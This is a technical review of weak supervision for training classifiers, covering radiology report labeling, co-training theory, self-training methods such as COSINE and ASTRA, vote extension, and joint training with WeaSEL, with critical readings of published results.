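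In their second case, 102 crowd workers served as the labeling functions for 505 tweets about the weather. Twenty workers sorted each tweet into one of five sentiment categories, and they often disagreed. A text model trained on the combined grades reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for hand labels and 62.5% for an unweighted average of the grades. Ratner and colleagues group this task with the X-rays because the model works without the workers. But the workers read the same tweets as the model, so if sarcasm misleads most of them, the model can learn the same mistake.

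### Four medical tasks

*Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test on four tasks with data from Stanford. The last column compares the AUC of weakly supervised models with that of the same networks trained on hand labels for all the data.

| Task | Training examples | Rules | Source of hand labels | Weak labels against hand labels |
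|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 50,000 | 20 | Radiologist reading the image | No significant difference |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | 30,000 | 18 | Radiologist reading the image | Several points higher |
| Bleeding in head CT scans | 4,000 | 7 | Annotator reading the report | No significant difference |
| Seizure onset in brain recordings (EEG) | 30,000 | 11 | EEG technicians | Lower, about level with 3,000 hand labels |

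Clinicians spent less than eight hours per task on the rules, which averaged six lines of code each, and used 200 labeled reports per task to develop them. At the published median reading time of 1 minute 38 seconds, labeling 50,000 chest X-rays would take about 1,360 hours. Dunnmon and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced labeling time by 96% on average. But radiologists had already recorded the X-rays as "normal" or "abnormal" while interpreting them, so a hospital that keeps such records already has the hand labels.

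On average, the weakly supervised models were within 1.75 points of models trained on all the hand labels. If the knee model's lead partly offsets the other three models' deficits in that average, those deficits total more than 7 points, and the EEG model probably accounts for most of them. The weakly supervised models were also 10.25 points ahead of models trained on a tenth of the hand labels, but they had ten times as many training examples.

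The CT result is weaker than it looks. Its hand labels came from a person reading the reports, so matching them shows only that seven rules can replace that person. Someone reading the scans might have produced better labels. Only 39 of the 340 scans with expert labels showed bleeding, and half of the 340 were used for tuning. That left about 20 positive scans in each test, which could easily miss a real difference.

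The chest and knee rules were fairly accurate but left many reports unlabeled. To expand coverage before training the image model, Dunnmon and colleagues trained a text model on the label model's output and used it to label every report. Training the image model on these labels, rather than directly on the label model's output, raised its AUC by about 4 points on both tasks. On the CT and EEG tasks, where the rules already covered the data, the extra step made no significant difference.

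Dunnmon and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and added unlabeled cases, and every image or EEG model improved. The chest X-ray models improved about as fast as they did with additional hand labels, and on CT scans weak and hand labels gave very similar results at every dataset size. The errors in the weak labels had therefore not yet stopped the models from learning. But Dunnmon and colleagues scored the text models on the development set and the image models on the test set, so the scores don't show whether any image model was more accurate than its own training labels.

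### Reports read by language models

Language models can now replace the hand-written rules. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. GPT-4o marked 25 to 29 findings per report as present, absent or uncertain. Image classifiers trained on these labels had average AUCs of 76 to 81, and the elbow classifiers did almost as well on images from a second hospital.

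GPT-4o's labels were 98.6% correct, as judged against the report. The test labels for the image classifiers came from the same check, and the annotators consulted follow-up images only to settle uncertain findings. If the radiologist left out a finding, it counts as absent in both training and testing, so a classifier that detects it is marked wrong and gets no credit for correcting the report.

Kreutzer and colleagues also compared classifiers that treated uncertain findings as present with classifiers that treated them as absent, and found no significant difference. But by their counts, uncertain findings made up less than 1% of the labels used for training and validation, so the choice could hardly have mattered. GPT-4o had also missed many uncertain findings. In the first hospital's test sets, it flagged 71 of the 125 reports that contained one.

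### Co-training and the two-view argument

The theoretical case for separate inputs goes back to Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). They split each example into two views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it. They assume that either view alone determines the label, and that the views are independent given the label. In radiology, $x_1$ would be the report and $x_2$ the image.

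If a rule reads only $x_1$, its output is unrelated to $x_2$ among examples with the same true label. For a model that reads only $x_2$, the rule's mistakes then act like random errors, which average out with enough data. This doesn't happen when the model reads the same text as the rule, because the text completely determines the rule's vote.

The rule can be quite poor. Let $p$ be the share of examples that are truly positive, $s$ the share that the rule labels positive, and $q$ the share of those positive labels that are right. The rule misses a fraction $\alpha$ of the true positives and wrongly labels a fraction $\beta$ of the negatives positive, where

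$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{qs}{p}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-q)s}{1-p}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{s(q-p)}{p(1-p)} .$$

Blum and Mitchell prove that a model can learn from such labels if $\alpha + \beta < 1$ and the model could learn the task despite ordinary random label noise. The sum is below 1 whenever $q > p$, that is, when the rule's positive labels are right more often than random picks would be.

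For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a rule labels 4% of reports positive and is right 80% of the time when it does. The rule misses 68% of the patients with the condition, so it labels 32% of them positive, along with 0.9% of the others. If the images clearly show who has the condition, an image model that learns these probabilities can separate the two groups perfectly with a cutoff of about 16%, but not with the usual 50%. The choice of cutoff doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks images. Instead of changing the cutoff, Blum and Mitchell flip some labels at random in their proof until the rates of misses and false alarms are equal and below one half.

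In weak supervision, labels go only from the rules to the model. Blum and Mitchell tested a two-way version on 1,051 university web pages, of which 22% were course home pages. Starting with 12 labeled pages, they trained one classifier on the page text and another on the link text, and let each one label new examples for both to train on. The combined classifier had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labeled pages alone.

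"Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training" describes its independence assumption as somewhat plausible, because different people write a page and the links to it, but suggests that its own theorem makes the assumption less plausible. The theorem implies that, if the assumption holds, one weak rule and enough unlabeled data are sufficient to learn the category, and a result that strong casts doubt on the assumption.

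### Faint findings that the report leaves out

Independence is even less plausible in radiology, because the radiologist writes the report while looking at the image. Suppose 70% of abnormalities are clear and 30% are faint, and radiologists mention 95% of the clear ones and 20% of the faint ones. The rules label a case negative if the report doesn't mention an abnormality. The last column assumes unlimited data, a cutoff of 50%, and an image model that can distinguish clear, faint and absent abnormalities.

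| Abnormality | Share | Labeled positive | Found by the image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Faint | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 72.5% | 70% |

The image model finds fewer abnormalities than its training labels mark. If radiologists had omitted the same share of abnormalities (27.5%) at random, the model would have found them all. A lower cutoff could recover the faint ones as long as radiologists falsely mention abnormalities in fewer than 20% of normal cases, but choosing that cutoff would require some labels from people who read the images. If radiologists never mentioned faint abnormalities, no cutoff would help.

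*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) provides evidence that omissions are common. It compares report labels with expert readings of 1,000 chest X-rays, most of them chosen because the report mentioned a finding. In 239 cases the report label was "normal" but the experts had marked an abnormality in the image, and in 194 cases the reverse was true. Borderline findings caused some of these disagreements.

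*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) describes omissions that follow a different pattern. For 500 chest X-ray studies, it compares the labels of a radiologist who read only the report summaries with the majority vote of five radiologists who read only the images. The report labels missed 101 of the 151 enlarged hearts seen in the images, partly because radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. An image model trained on such labels can probably recognize many intensive care patients by the tubes in the picture, so it could learn not to label their hearts as enlarged.

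A labeler can instead abstain when the report doesn't mention a finding. *GreenRFM* (2026), a project on CT scans, prompts its language model to use a separate code when a report is ambiguous or lacks information about a finding. Abstaining avoids the false negative labels but leaves few labeled examples of findings that radiologists tend to omit.

Other label errors occur when software extracts the wrong label from a report, and these fit the two-view argument better. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset with labels extracted from reports. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on about 70 images, and in 61 of those cases the report supported the radiologist. The software had missed a negation, for instance, or misinterpreted the context. The wording that caused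 such an error isn't part of the image model's input, so the error is closer to random noise. It may still be related to the image, because radiologists may word their reports more cautiously when a finding is faint.

A language model that reads reports accurately mainly removes these misreadings and leaves the omissions. Better extraction may therefore improve the labels more than it improves the image model, which could have averaged out many of the misreadings anyway.

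### Information that only the report contains

Co-training also assumes that each view alone determines the label. But radiologists who write reports know the patient's history and often have earlier images. One report that Jain and colleagues examined mentions "decreased pulmonary edema" (less fluid in the lungs). The report reader labeled edema positive, but the radiologists who saw only the current image labeled it negative. The same kind of disagreement occurred in 49 of the 500 studies for edema and in 65 for fluid around the lungs. Jain and colleagues attribute these disagreements partly to earlier images and, for fluid around the lungs, partly to different thresholds for calling a finding positive.

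In these cases, the report may be right about the patient's condition, which an image model can't reliably match, but it is wrong about what the image shows, which the image model might correct. The same image model could therefore outperform its weak labels when experts label the test set from the images alone, and fall short of them when the test labels also draw on the patient's history.

A report can also cover more than the model's input. In the EEG task, each report describes a whole recording, but the end model classifies 12-second clips, so a report that mentions a seizure doesn't show which clips contain it. Dunnmon and colleagues trained a small network on hand-labeled clips to find likely seizures. They set its cutoff so strictly that every clip it selected in the development set contained a seizure, but it found only 15% of the seizures there. The end model may have trained mostly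 on obvious seizures, which could explain part of its deficit. Dunnmon and colleagues instead cite the difficulty of the task and the large differences between children's recordings.

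## Training on examples where every rule abstains

Most weak supervision pipelines discard the examples that no rule covers before training the end model. *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the default practice. The end model then has to classify a kind of example it never trained on. In the spam task, it trains only on comments that are very short or contain a phrase some rule looks for. Its training data doesn't directly show how common spam is among the other comments, or which words indicate spam in them.

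Semi-supervised learning, the obvious remedy, trains on labeled and unlabeled examples together, but most methods assume that labels are missing completely at random, according to *Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021), and if that is false they can do worse than training on the labeled examples alone. The assumption is false here because rules abstain based on what an example contains.

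### Self-training with COSINE

Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision*, built COSINE to self-train on covered and uncovered examples alike. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on the majority votes for covered examples, and stop early, before it memorizes the rules' mistakes.
2. Use the model to compute class probabilities for every example, covered or not, and turn them into new labels.
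3. Weight each new label by its confidence, and leave out those below a threshold.
4. Train on the rest, and return to step 2 at regular intervals.

Let $f_j$ be the model's probability for class $j$ on one example, $F_j$ the sum of $f_j^2$ over the current batch of examples, and $C$ the number of classes. The new label $\hat{y}$ and its weight $\omega$ are

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{f_j^2/F_j}{\sum_k f_k^2/F_k}, \qquad \omega = 1 - \frac{H(\hat{y})}{\log C},$$

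where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes and $F_1 = F_2$. A prediction of 0.8 becomes a label of 0.94 with a weight of 0.68, while a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.69 with a weight of only 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, COSINE would train on the first example and skip the second.

The contrastive term applies to pairs of confident examples. It adds $d^2$ to the loss when the two examples have the same new label and $\max(0, \gamma - d)^2$ when they don't, where $d$ is the distance between their representations. Training therefore pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart until they are at least $\gamma$ from each other. Another term penalizes overconfident predictions.

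The table compares COSINE with the model from step 1, which trains only on covered examples. Scores are accuracies, except on MIT-R, which uses F1.

| Dataset | Coverage | Covered examples only | COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 56.4% | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| IMDb | 87.5% | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| Yelp | 82.8% | 81.8 | 96.0 |
| MIT-R (restaurant queries) | 13.5% | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| TREC | 95.0% | 65.7 | 82.6 |
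| ChemProt | 85.9% | 51.3 | 54.4 |
| WiC (word senses) | 63.4% | 63.5 | 67.7 |

COSINE's largest gain, 16.9 points, is on TREC, where only 5% of the training questions are uncovered. If the test questions have similar coverage, better predictions on the uncovered ones could have added at most about 5 points. The gain is only 3.6 points on MIT-R, which has by far the most uncovered data. COSINE also replaces the weak labels of covered examples, which probably accounts for most of its benefit on the high-coverage datasets.

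Self-training alone helps little on some tasks. Without the confidence weights, the contrastive term and the overconfidence penalty, it improved accuracy by only 0.8 points on Yelp and 0.4 on IMDb.

COSINE uses no clean labels for training, but it was one of the methods whose gains nearly vanished when Zhu and colleagues removed the clean validation labels. On the BOXWRENCH tasks of 2025, it didn't consistently improve on an end model trained on majority votes. How many clean labels it takes to beat COSINE is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues put the number at about 750 on AGNews, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a method that beat COSINE there with 40.

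### ASTRA's rule-attention teacher

*Self-Training with Weak Supervision* (Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) presents ASTRA, which first trains a student model on a small set of clean labels and uses it to label all the unlabeled examples. A second network, the teacher, then combines the student's prediction for each example with the votes of whichever rules apply. The student is retrained on the combined labels and the clean ones, and the cycle repeats until it converges.

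The teacher gives each rule a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the example, so it can trust a rule in one context and ignore it in another. If $r$ rules vote on an example, the combined label is

$$q = \frac{1}{r+1}\Big(\sum_{j} a_j q_j + a_S\, p + a_u u\Big), \qquad a_u = r + 1 - \sum_j a_j - a_S .$$

Here $q_j$ is the vote of rule $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. The student's prediction is $p$, its weight is $a_S$, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. Suppose the student gives a comment a 90% probability of being spam and has a weight of 0.8. If no rule applies, the combined probability of spam is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. If one rule with a weight of 0.3 votes ham, the combined probability falls to $(0.72 + 0.9 \times 0.5)/2 = 0.585$.

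On an uncovered example, the teacher only returns a less confident version of the student's prediction, and its training objective makes that version more confident over time. One term of the objective fits the clean labels, and the other favors confident combined labels on unlabeled examples. When no rule votes, the easiest way to minimize the second term is to raise the student's weight to 1, whether or not the student is right. The clean labels are the main protection against this.

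The closest comparison is a model trained first on Snorkel's labels for covered examples and then on the same clean labels. Scores for SMS, MIT-R and Spouse are F1, and the rest are accuracies.

| Dataset | Coverage | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Snorkel, then clean labels | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 95% | 68 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 80.3 |
| SMS | 40% | 69 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| YouTube | 87% | 100 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
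| Census | 100% | 83 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| MIT-R | 14% | 1,842 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Spouse | 25% | 100 | 47.9 | 49.2 | 62.3 |

ASTRA is about 6 points ahead on average. Census has no uncovered examples, so its gain must come from something else, and TREC has few. Uncovered examples are more likely to explain the 13-point gain on Spouse, where the rules abstain on three quarters of the examples. Self-training without any rules reached only 51.4 on Spouse, so the gain there seems to depend on both the rules and the extra data.

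ASTRA's advantage was largest when rules were scarce. With only one of the ten YouTube rules, chosen at random, it beat the Snorkel baseline by 19%. When Karamanolakis and colleagues removed the student's predictions from the teacher's inputs, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 85.3%. They attribute the drop to the loss of coverage, but the change also removed the student's vote on examples that the rules covered.

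### How the loop can reinforce an early error

Self-training makes the end model worse when the first model is confidently wrong about one kind of example. Suppose every rule in a spam project abstains on 600 comments, half of them spam. The comments the rules did cover were mostly ham, so the first end model tends to predict ham whenever it finds no familiar phrase. The next model then trains on any spam that the first model labeled ham confidently enough to pass the threshold.

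| Uncovered comments | Total | Labeled ham | Labeled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | 300 | 270 (240) | 30 (5) |
| Spam | 300 | 200 (120) | 100 (20) |

The first model is right on 370 of the 600 comments, or 62%. Keeping only the confident labels raises accuracy to 68%, or 260 of 385. But among the spam comments, it raises the share of wrong labels from 67% to 86%, or 120 of 140.

If the next model can recognize these spam comments as a group but can't tell them apart, it learns their more common label, ham, and assigns it to all 300. If it also labels every ham comment correctly, its accuracy on uncovered comments falls from 62% to 50%. Every uncovered comment is then labeled ham, so further rounds have no spam labels there to correct the mistake.

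A validation set labeled by the rules would not reveal the problem, because it contains no uncovered comments. Labeling 50 uncovered comments by hand would probably reveal it, since about 25 would be spam and the first model would have marked only about 11 as spam.

COSINE partly protects against this by dividing by $F_j$, which reduces the share of any class that dominates a batch. If the model gave every comment in a batch a 70% probability of ham, each new label would become 50% ham and 50% spam, with a weight of zero. The protection is weaker if the same batch contains confident spam predictions on covered comments, and it could do harm in tasks where one class really is rare.

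Self-training can also correct a biased first model. On MIT-R, Yu and colleagues found that the first model mislabeled many words as "Amenity", and that self-training corrected many of its errors within three rounds. They also report that if the first stage runs for too many training steps, the model fits the rules' errors so closely that self-training can't correct them.

### Copying votes to similar examples

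Another approach fills in missing votes before any end model trains. Solmaz, Cirillo and colleagues (2022), in *Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision*, take each rule in turn and look at the examples on which it abstains. Every nearby example that the rule did label exerts a pull of

$$\frac{\beta}{\text{distance}^{\alpha}},$$

which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the total is far enough from zero, the rule receives a vote on the new example too. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, two spam comments at distances of 0.5 and 1 and a ham comment at a distance of 2 give $2 + 1 - 0.5 = 2.5$. With a threshold of 2, the rule now votes spam. The label model then combines the fuller table of votes as usual.

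Solmaz and colleagues compared the resulting end models with ones trained on Snorkel's original labels. They trained without clean labels but chose the thresholds by hand for each dataset.

| Dataset | Rules | Labeled examples, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 5 | 916 → 1,273 | 54 → 75 | 3 → 64 |
| Red wine quality | 3 | 247 → 375 | 61 → 71 | 65 → 72 |
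| White wine quality | 3 | 1,995 → 3,269 | 50 → 63 | 44 → 78 |
| Rain in Australia | 6 | 2,384 → 3,415 | 54 → 59 | 8 → 42 |

These gains are less impressive than they look. The precision and recall on white wine imply that about 65% of the wines count as good. Calling every wine good would therefore give about 65% accuracy and an F1 of about 79, slightly better than the new end model. On the rain task, always predicting a dry day would be right about 80% of the time. The YouTube baseline found only 2% of the spam, although end models with the usual ten rules exceed 90% accuracy on that dataset. The red wine result is more convincing, since always giving the same answer would be right only about 57% of the time.

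Extending votes can also hurt performance. On YouTube, it raised F1 with five to eight rules, but the same setting could lower F1 with more rules. The rules then covered more comments on their own, and the copied votes mostly added noise. Solmaz and colleagues propose a formula that extends fewer votes as coverage, overlap and conflict increase.

The result depends heavily on which examples count as close. Epoxy, the method in *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020), measures distance between pretrained embeddings. The accuracy of a copied vote depends on the rule's accuracy on the neighbor and on how often neighbors share a true label. If a rule is right 90% of the time, and 85% of neighbors share a label in a two-class task, a copied vote is right with probability $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.78$, assuming the two are independent. Copying votes across larger distances therefore adds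 coverage but makes them less accurate.

*Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) presents Liger, which also uses embeddings to extend votes and estimate rule accuracies in finer detail. The paper theoretically analyzes how performance relates to the smoothness of the embeddings and tests Liger on six text and video datasets.

### Training on fewer covered examples

Another option is to leave out the uncovered examples and some of the covered ones too. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) drop covered examples whose weak labels look doubtful. They identify these with the cut statistic, which compares each example's weak label with those of its nearest neighbors in a pretrained representation.

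Suppose a review has 20 equally close neighbors and the two classes are equally common. If the labels were random, an average of 10 neighbors would have a different label from the review, with a standard deviation of 2.24. A review with 3 differently labeled neighbors gets a score of $(3-10)/2.24 = -3.1$, and one with 12 gets $0.9$. The method keeps the fraction of examples with the lowest scores. It would probably drop the "incredible burden" review, because its neighbors are mostly negative. But it would keep a cluster of sentences about postponed weddings if a rule had labeled them all as marriages, since each would have the same label as its neighbors.

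Lang and colleagues report that dropping some of the labels gives gains of up to 19 points over training on all covered examples. They used clean validation labels to choose the fraction of labels to keep. They weren't sure beforehand that dropping labels would help, because an end model with the same representation might have made the same corrections by itself.

Li and colleagues later tested the cut statistic and COSINE against the same baseline. They always used RoBERTa as the end model, produced the weak labels with Snorkel, and chose the settings using clean validation labels. Scores on Spouse are F1 scores.

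| Dataset | Coverage | Covered examples only | Cut statistic | COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.6% | 87.4 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Yelp | 82.8% | 92.5 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| YouTube | 87.7% | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| AGNews | 69.1% | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| TREC | 95.1% | 64.6 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Spouse | 25.8% | 21.5 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| ChemProt | 85.6% | 57.2 | 58.7 | 57.3 |

COSINE adds training data and the cut statistic removes it, but both gain about 2 points on average. COSINE's gain on Yelp is 1.3 points here, compared with 14.2 in the original paper, mainly because the baseline is almost 11 points higher. Careful tuning of the baseline probably explains much of the difference.

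### When uncovered examples help

Methods like COSINE change several things at once, so their results don't show whether the uncovered examples matter. Li and colleagues separated three choices:

- Thresholding drops covered examples with doubtful labels, judged by the label model's confidence or the cut statistic.
- Semi-supervised learning trains on the examples that have no label, through self-training or one of several other techniques.
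- Relabeling replaces the weak labels of covered examples with new ones based on the end model's predictions.

They tested all eight combinations with RoBERTa and used clean validation labels to choose the best version of each. The middle column shows the average accuracy over the six datasets in the previous table other than Spouse.

| Combination | Six datasets | Spouse (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 21.5 |
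| Thresholding | 82.6 | 26.3 |
| Semi-supervised learning | 82.0 | 34.3 |
| Relabeling | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Thresholding and semi-supervised learning | 83.4 | 52.9 |
| Thresholding and relabeling | 84.1 | 23.6 |
| Semi-supervised learning and relabeling | 82.8 | 36.5 |
| All three | 84.5 | 53.1 |

On the six datasets, thresholding and relabeling achieve 90% of the total gain without using any uncovered examples. With a smaller neural network on frozen RoBERTa features, or on raw features for census records, they achieve 68%, so uncovered examples may matter more for weaker end models.

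On Spouse, by contrast, the rules cover only a quarter of the examples, and semi-supervised learning combined with thresholding more than doubles F1. In WRENCH, BERT scored far below the label model's 46.6 on this task, so using the unlabeled examples seems to raise the end model from well below its weak labels to above them. Not all of the gain comes from uncovered examples, because thresholding also moves some covered examples into the unlabeled set. The gain also depends on the label model, since a similar method reached only 34.7 with majority vote instead of Snorkel.

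Li and colleagues then tested how much an end model loses by ignoring uncovered examples when its labels are perfect. They trained one model on clean labels for only the covered examples and another on clean labels for the full training set. On the six datasets, the difference was less than 2.5 points. The main problem on those benchmarks is therefore wrong labels, which training on uncovered examples doesn't directly fix.

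To test lower coverage, the researchers used smaller sets of rules on ten tasks, including Banking77 and Massive18, which has 18 categories of requests to voice assistants. On seven of the ten, the model trained on clean labels for covered examples got significantly worse as coverage fell. Semi-supervised learning consistently beat relabeling on these tasks at low coverage, by up to 16 points. On three tasks based on tables of numbers or categories, semi-supervised learning with 20 or fewer rules matched the results of 40 rules.

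IMDb, Yelp and AGNews were the exceptions. Even when the rules covered only 10–20% of the examples, clean labels on those examples gave almost the same accuracy as clean labels on all examples, and semi-supervised learning had no clear advantage. A review that contains a rule's keyword usually contains many other opinion words, so a pretrained model can probably learn the task from covered reviews alone. In banking queries, rules that cover only some of the ways to ask about a lost card may leave out wording that the model needs. The expansion bounds use a similar condition, that uncovered examples have enough covered neighbors.

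Low coverage could hurt because there are fewer training examples or because the covered ones are unrepresentative. Li and colleagues compared the covered examples with a random sample of the same size, again with clean labels. Where low coverage hurt, most of the loss came from the covered examples being unrepresentative. Writing more rules for the same kind of comment would therefore help less than writing one for a kind that no rule covers. Semi-supervised learning helped when the covered examples were unrepresentative, even though it usually assumes that labels are missing at random.

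Li and colleagues recommend trying semi-supervised learning when coverage is below about 35%. Their low-coverage results are somewhat optimistic because they mostly selected the most accurate rules using clean labels for the training set, which a real project wouldn't have.

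## Training the aggregation and the end model together

Self-training and relabeling start from weak labels that a label model or majority vote has already produced. Joint methods train the aggregation and the end model at the same time, so what the end model learns from the text can change the weak labels.

### One stage or two

A label model that uses only the votes can't learn that a rule is reliable on some inputs and unreliable on others. Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, describe a rule that labels a phone review positive if it contains "highly recommend". The rule fails on "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service". A vote-only label model can only give the rule less weight on every input, even though the rest of this review shows why the rule is wrong here. The label model also gets no feedback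 from the end model, which may have learned from other reviews that "poor service" is a complaint.

Two separate stages are easier to work with than a joint model. People can inspect the label model's estimated accuracies, swap in another label model, or reuse the same labels for a different end model. They can also recompute the labels quickly after editing a rule, whereas a joint model has to be completely retrained. *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) acknowledges this drawback and suggests developing the rules with a fast label model before switching to its joint one. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, joint models also generally can't use known dependencies between rules, though they may learn some implicitly.

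Training in separate stages also keeps the end model's errors from influencing the labels it learns from. Suppose one rule votes spam on a comment, another votes ham, and the end model wrongly favors ham. Joint training can resolve the conflict by giving the ham rule more weight, and the new label then seems to confirm the end model's mistake.

### How WeaSEL works

The joint model of Rühling Cachay and colleagues is called WeaSEL. It has two neural networks, an encoder that weights the rules and an ordinary end model. For each batch of covered examples, training works as follows:

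1. The encoder takes an example's features and its votes, and gives each of the $m$ rules a score $e_j$.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to $\sqrt{m}$.
3. The weights of the rules that voted for each class are added up, and a second softmax turns the totals into a soft label.
4. The end model predicts a label from the features alone.
5. The end model moves toward the soft label, and the encoder moves toward the end model's prediction.

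In symbols, with $\lambda_j$ for the vote of rule $j$, the weights and the soft label are

$$\theta_j = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{e^{\tau e_j}}{\sum_k e^{\tau e_k}}, \qquad s_c = \sum_{j:\,\lambda_j = c} \theta_j, \qquad P(y=c) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}} .$$

A smaller $\tau$ spreads the weight more evenly over the rules. With four rules, the weights add up to 2. Suppose one rule votes spam, two vote ham and one abstains. Equal weights of 0.5 give totals of 0.5 for spam and 1.0 for ham, so the probability of spam is 0.38. If the encoder gives the spam rule a weight of 1.2 and each ham rule 0.3, the probability rises to 0.65. The encoder can weight the rules differently on another comment with the same votes.

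The encoder can't overturn a unanimous vote, however. If "check out" is the only rule that fires on a harmless comment, the encoder can bring the soft label closer to 50% by shifting weight to the rules that abstained, but the label still favors spam. The end model has to correct the error.

### What prevents trivial agreement

If the encoder could output any label, the two networks could agree perfectly by labeling every comment ham. But WeaSEL's weights are always positive, so a comment with only spam votes gets a spam label and a comment with only ham votes gets a ham label. An end model that gives every comment the same label would disagree with some of these. The encoder's random initial parameters also produce something close to an equal vote, so both networks start from useful labels if the rules are better than chance.

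In step 5, each network treats the other's prediction as a fixed target. Rühling Cachay and colleagues do this by stopping the gradient, the signal that tells a network how to change, from passing through the target. The two losses are

$$L\big(y_f,\ \text{stop}(y_e)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad L\big(y_e,\ \text{stop}(y_f)\big),$$

where $y_f$ is the end model's prediction, $y_e$ is the soft label and $L$ is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is 0.67 when both networks give spam a probability of 60%, but only 0.06 when both give it 99%. If the gradient could pass through the targets, the networks could reduce the loss by becoming certain together, whether or not they were right. With the gradient stopped, two matching predictions give neither network a reason to change.

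Both safeguards matter. Letting the gradient through lowered F1 by 6 to 7 points on four tasks, and allowing negative weights lowered it by 10 to 19. With negative weights, the F1 on film reviews was 67.0, about what a classifier gets by labeling every review positive.

The safeguards don't rule out every useless solution. For instance, the encoder could put nearly all its weight on abstaining rules, and both networks could predict 50% for most examples. Rühling Cachay and colleagues saw such solutions only when training ran too long, and they recommend stopping early using a labeled validation set.

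### WeaSEL's results

The table gives the F1 of the same end model trained on labels from different sources. ProfTeacher is the task of distinguishing professors from teachers by their biographies.

| Task | Rules | Majority vote | Snorkel | WeaSEL | Validation labels only | All clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 9 | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 20.4 | – |
| ProfTeacher | 99 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 73.3 | 90.7 |
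| IMDb | 136 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| IMDb | 12 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 175 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 92.9 |

WeaSEL has the best score on four of the five tasks. On Amazon, it is 6.1 points ahead of Snorkel, the next best label model, but only 2.4 points ahead of majority vote. On that task, training the end model directly on the 500 validation labels works as well as majority vote.

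WeaSEL trains without clean labels, but Rühling Cachay and colleagues used 250 to 2,811 clean labels per task for validation. They used these labels to choose when to stop training, the learning rate and the cutoff between the classes. They tuned the other methods similarly, so the comparison is mostly fair. But the results are still open to Zhu and colleagues' objection that weak supervision depends on clean validation labels.

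For projects without a validation set, Rühling Cachay and colleagues recommend a $\tau$ of at most 1/3, which prevented collapse on all their datasets. They describe the loss in performance as small, but with a $\tau$ of 1/4, WeaSEL lost 2.3 points on ProfTeacher and 3.4 on IMDb with 12 rules, which put it slightly below majority vote on both.

On two tasks, an encoder that used only the votes did as well as one that also used the text. On two others it did 1.2 to 1.4 points worse, a smaller gap than the argument for joint training might suggest. Removing the encoder's hidden layers lowered performance more, by 2 to 5 points. Much of WeaSEL's advantage may therefore come from recognizing combinations of votes, guided by the end model's predictions.

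### Correlated and adversarial rules

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also tested WeaSEL with deliberately bad rules. In one test, they started with one rule that always gave the true label and another that voted at random, then added up to 2,000 copies of the random rule. WeaSEL's end model still performed as well as the same model trained on clean labels, with an AUC of about 0.97, while Snorkel and the label model from *Fast and Three-rious* did no better than chance.

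Another test replaced the copies with separate random rules. The label models failed with three of them, but WeaSEL tolerated up to ten before its performance began to deteriorate. The independence assumption holds in this test, but the perfect rule agrees with the random ones only as often as they agree with one another, so it can't be identified from the votes alone. The end model can still learn the perfect rule because its votes follow a pattern in the text.

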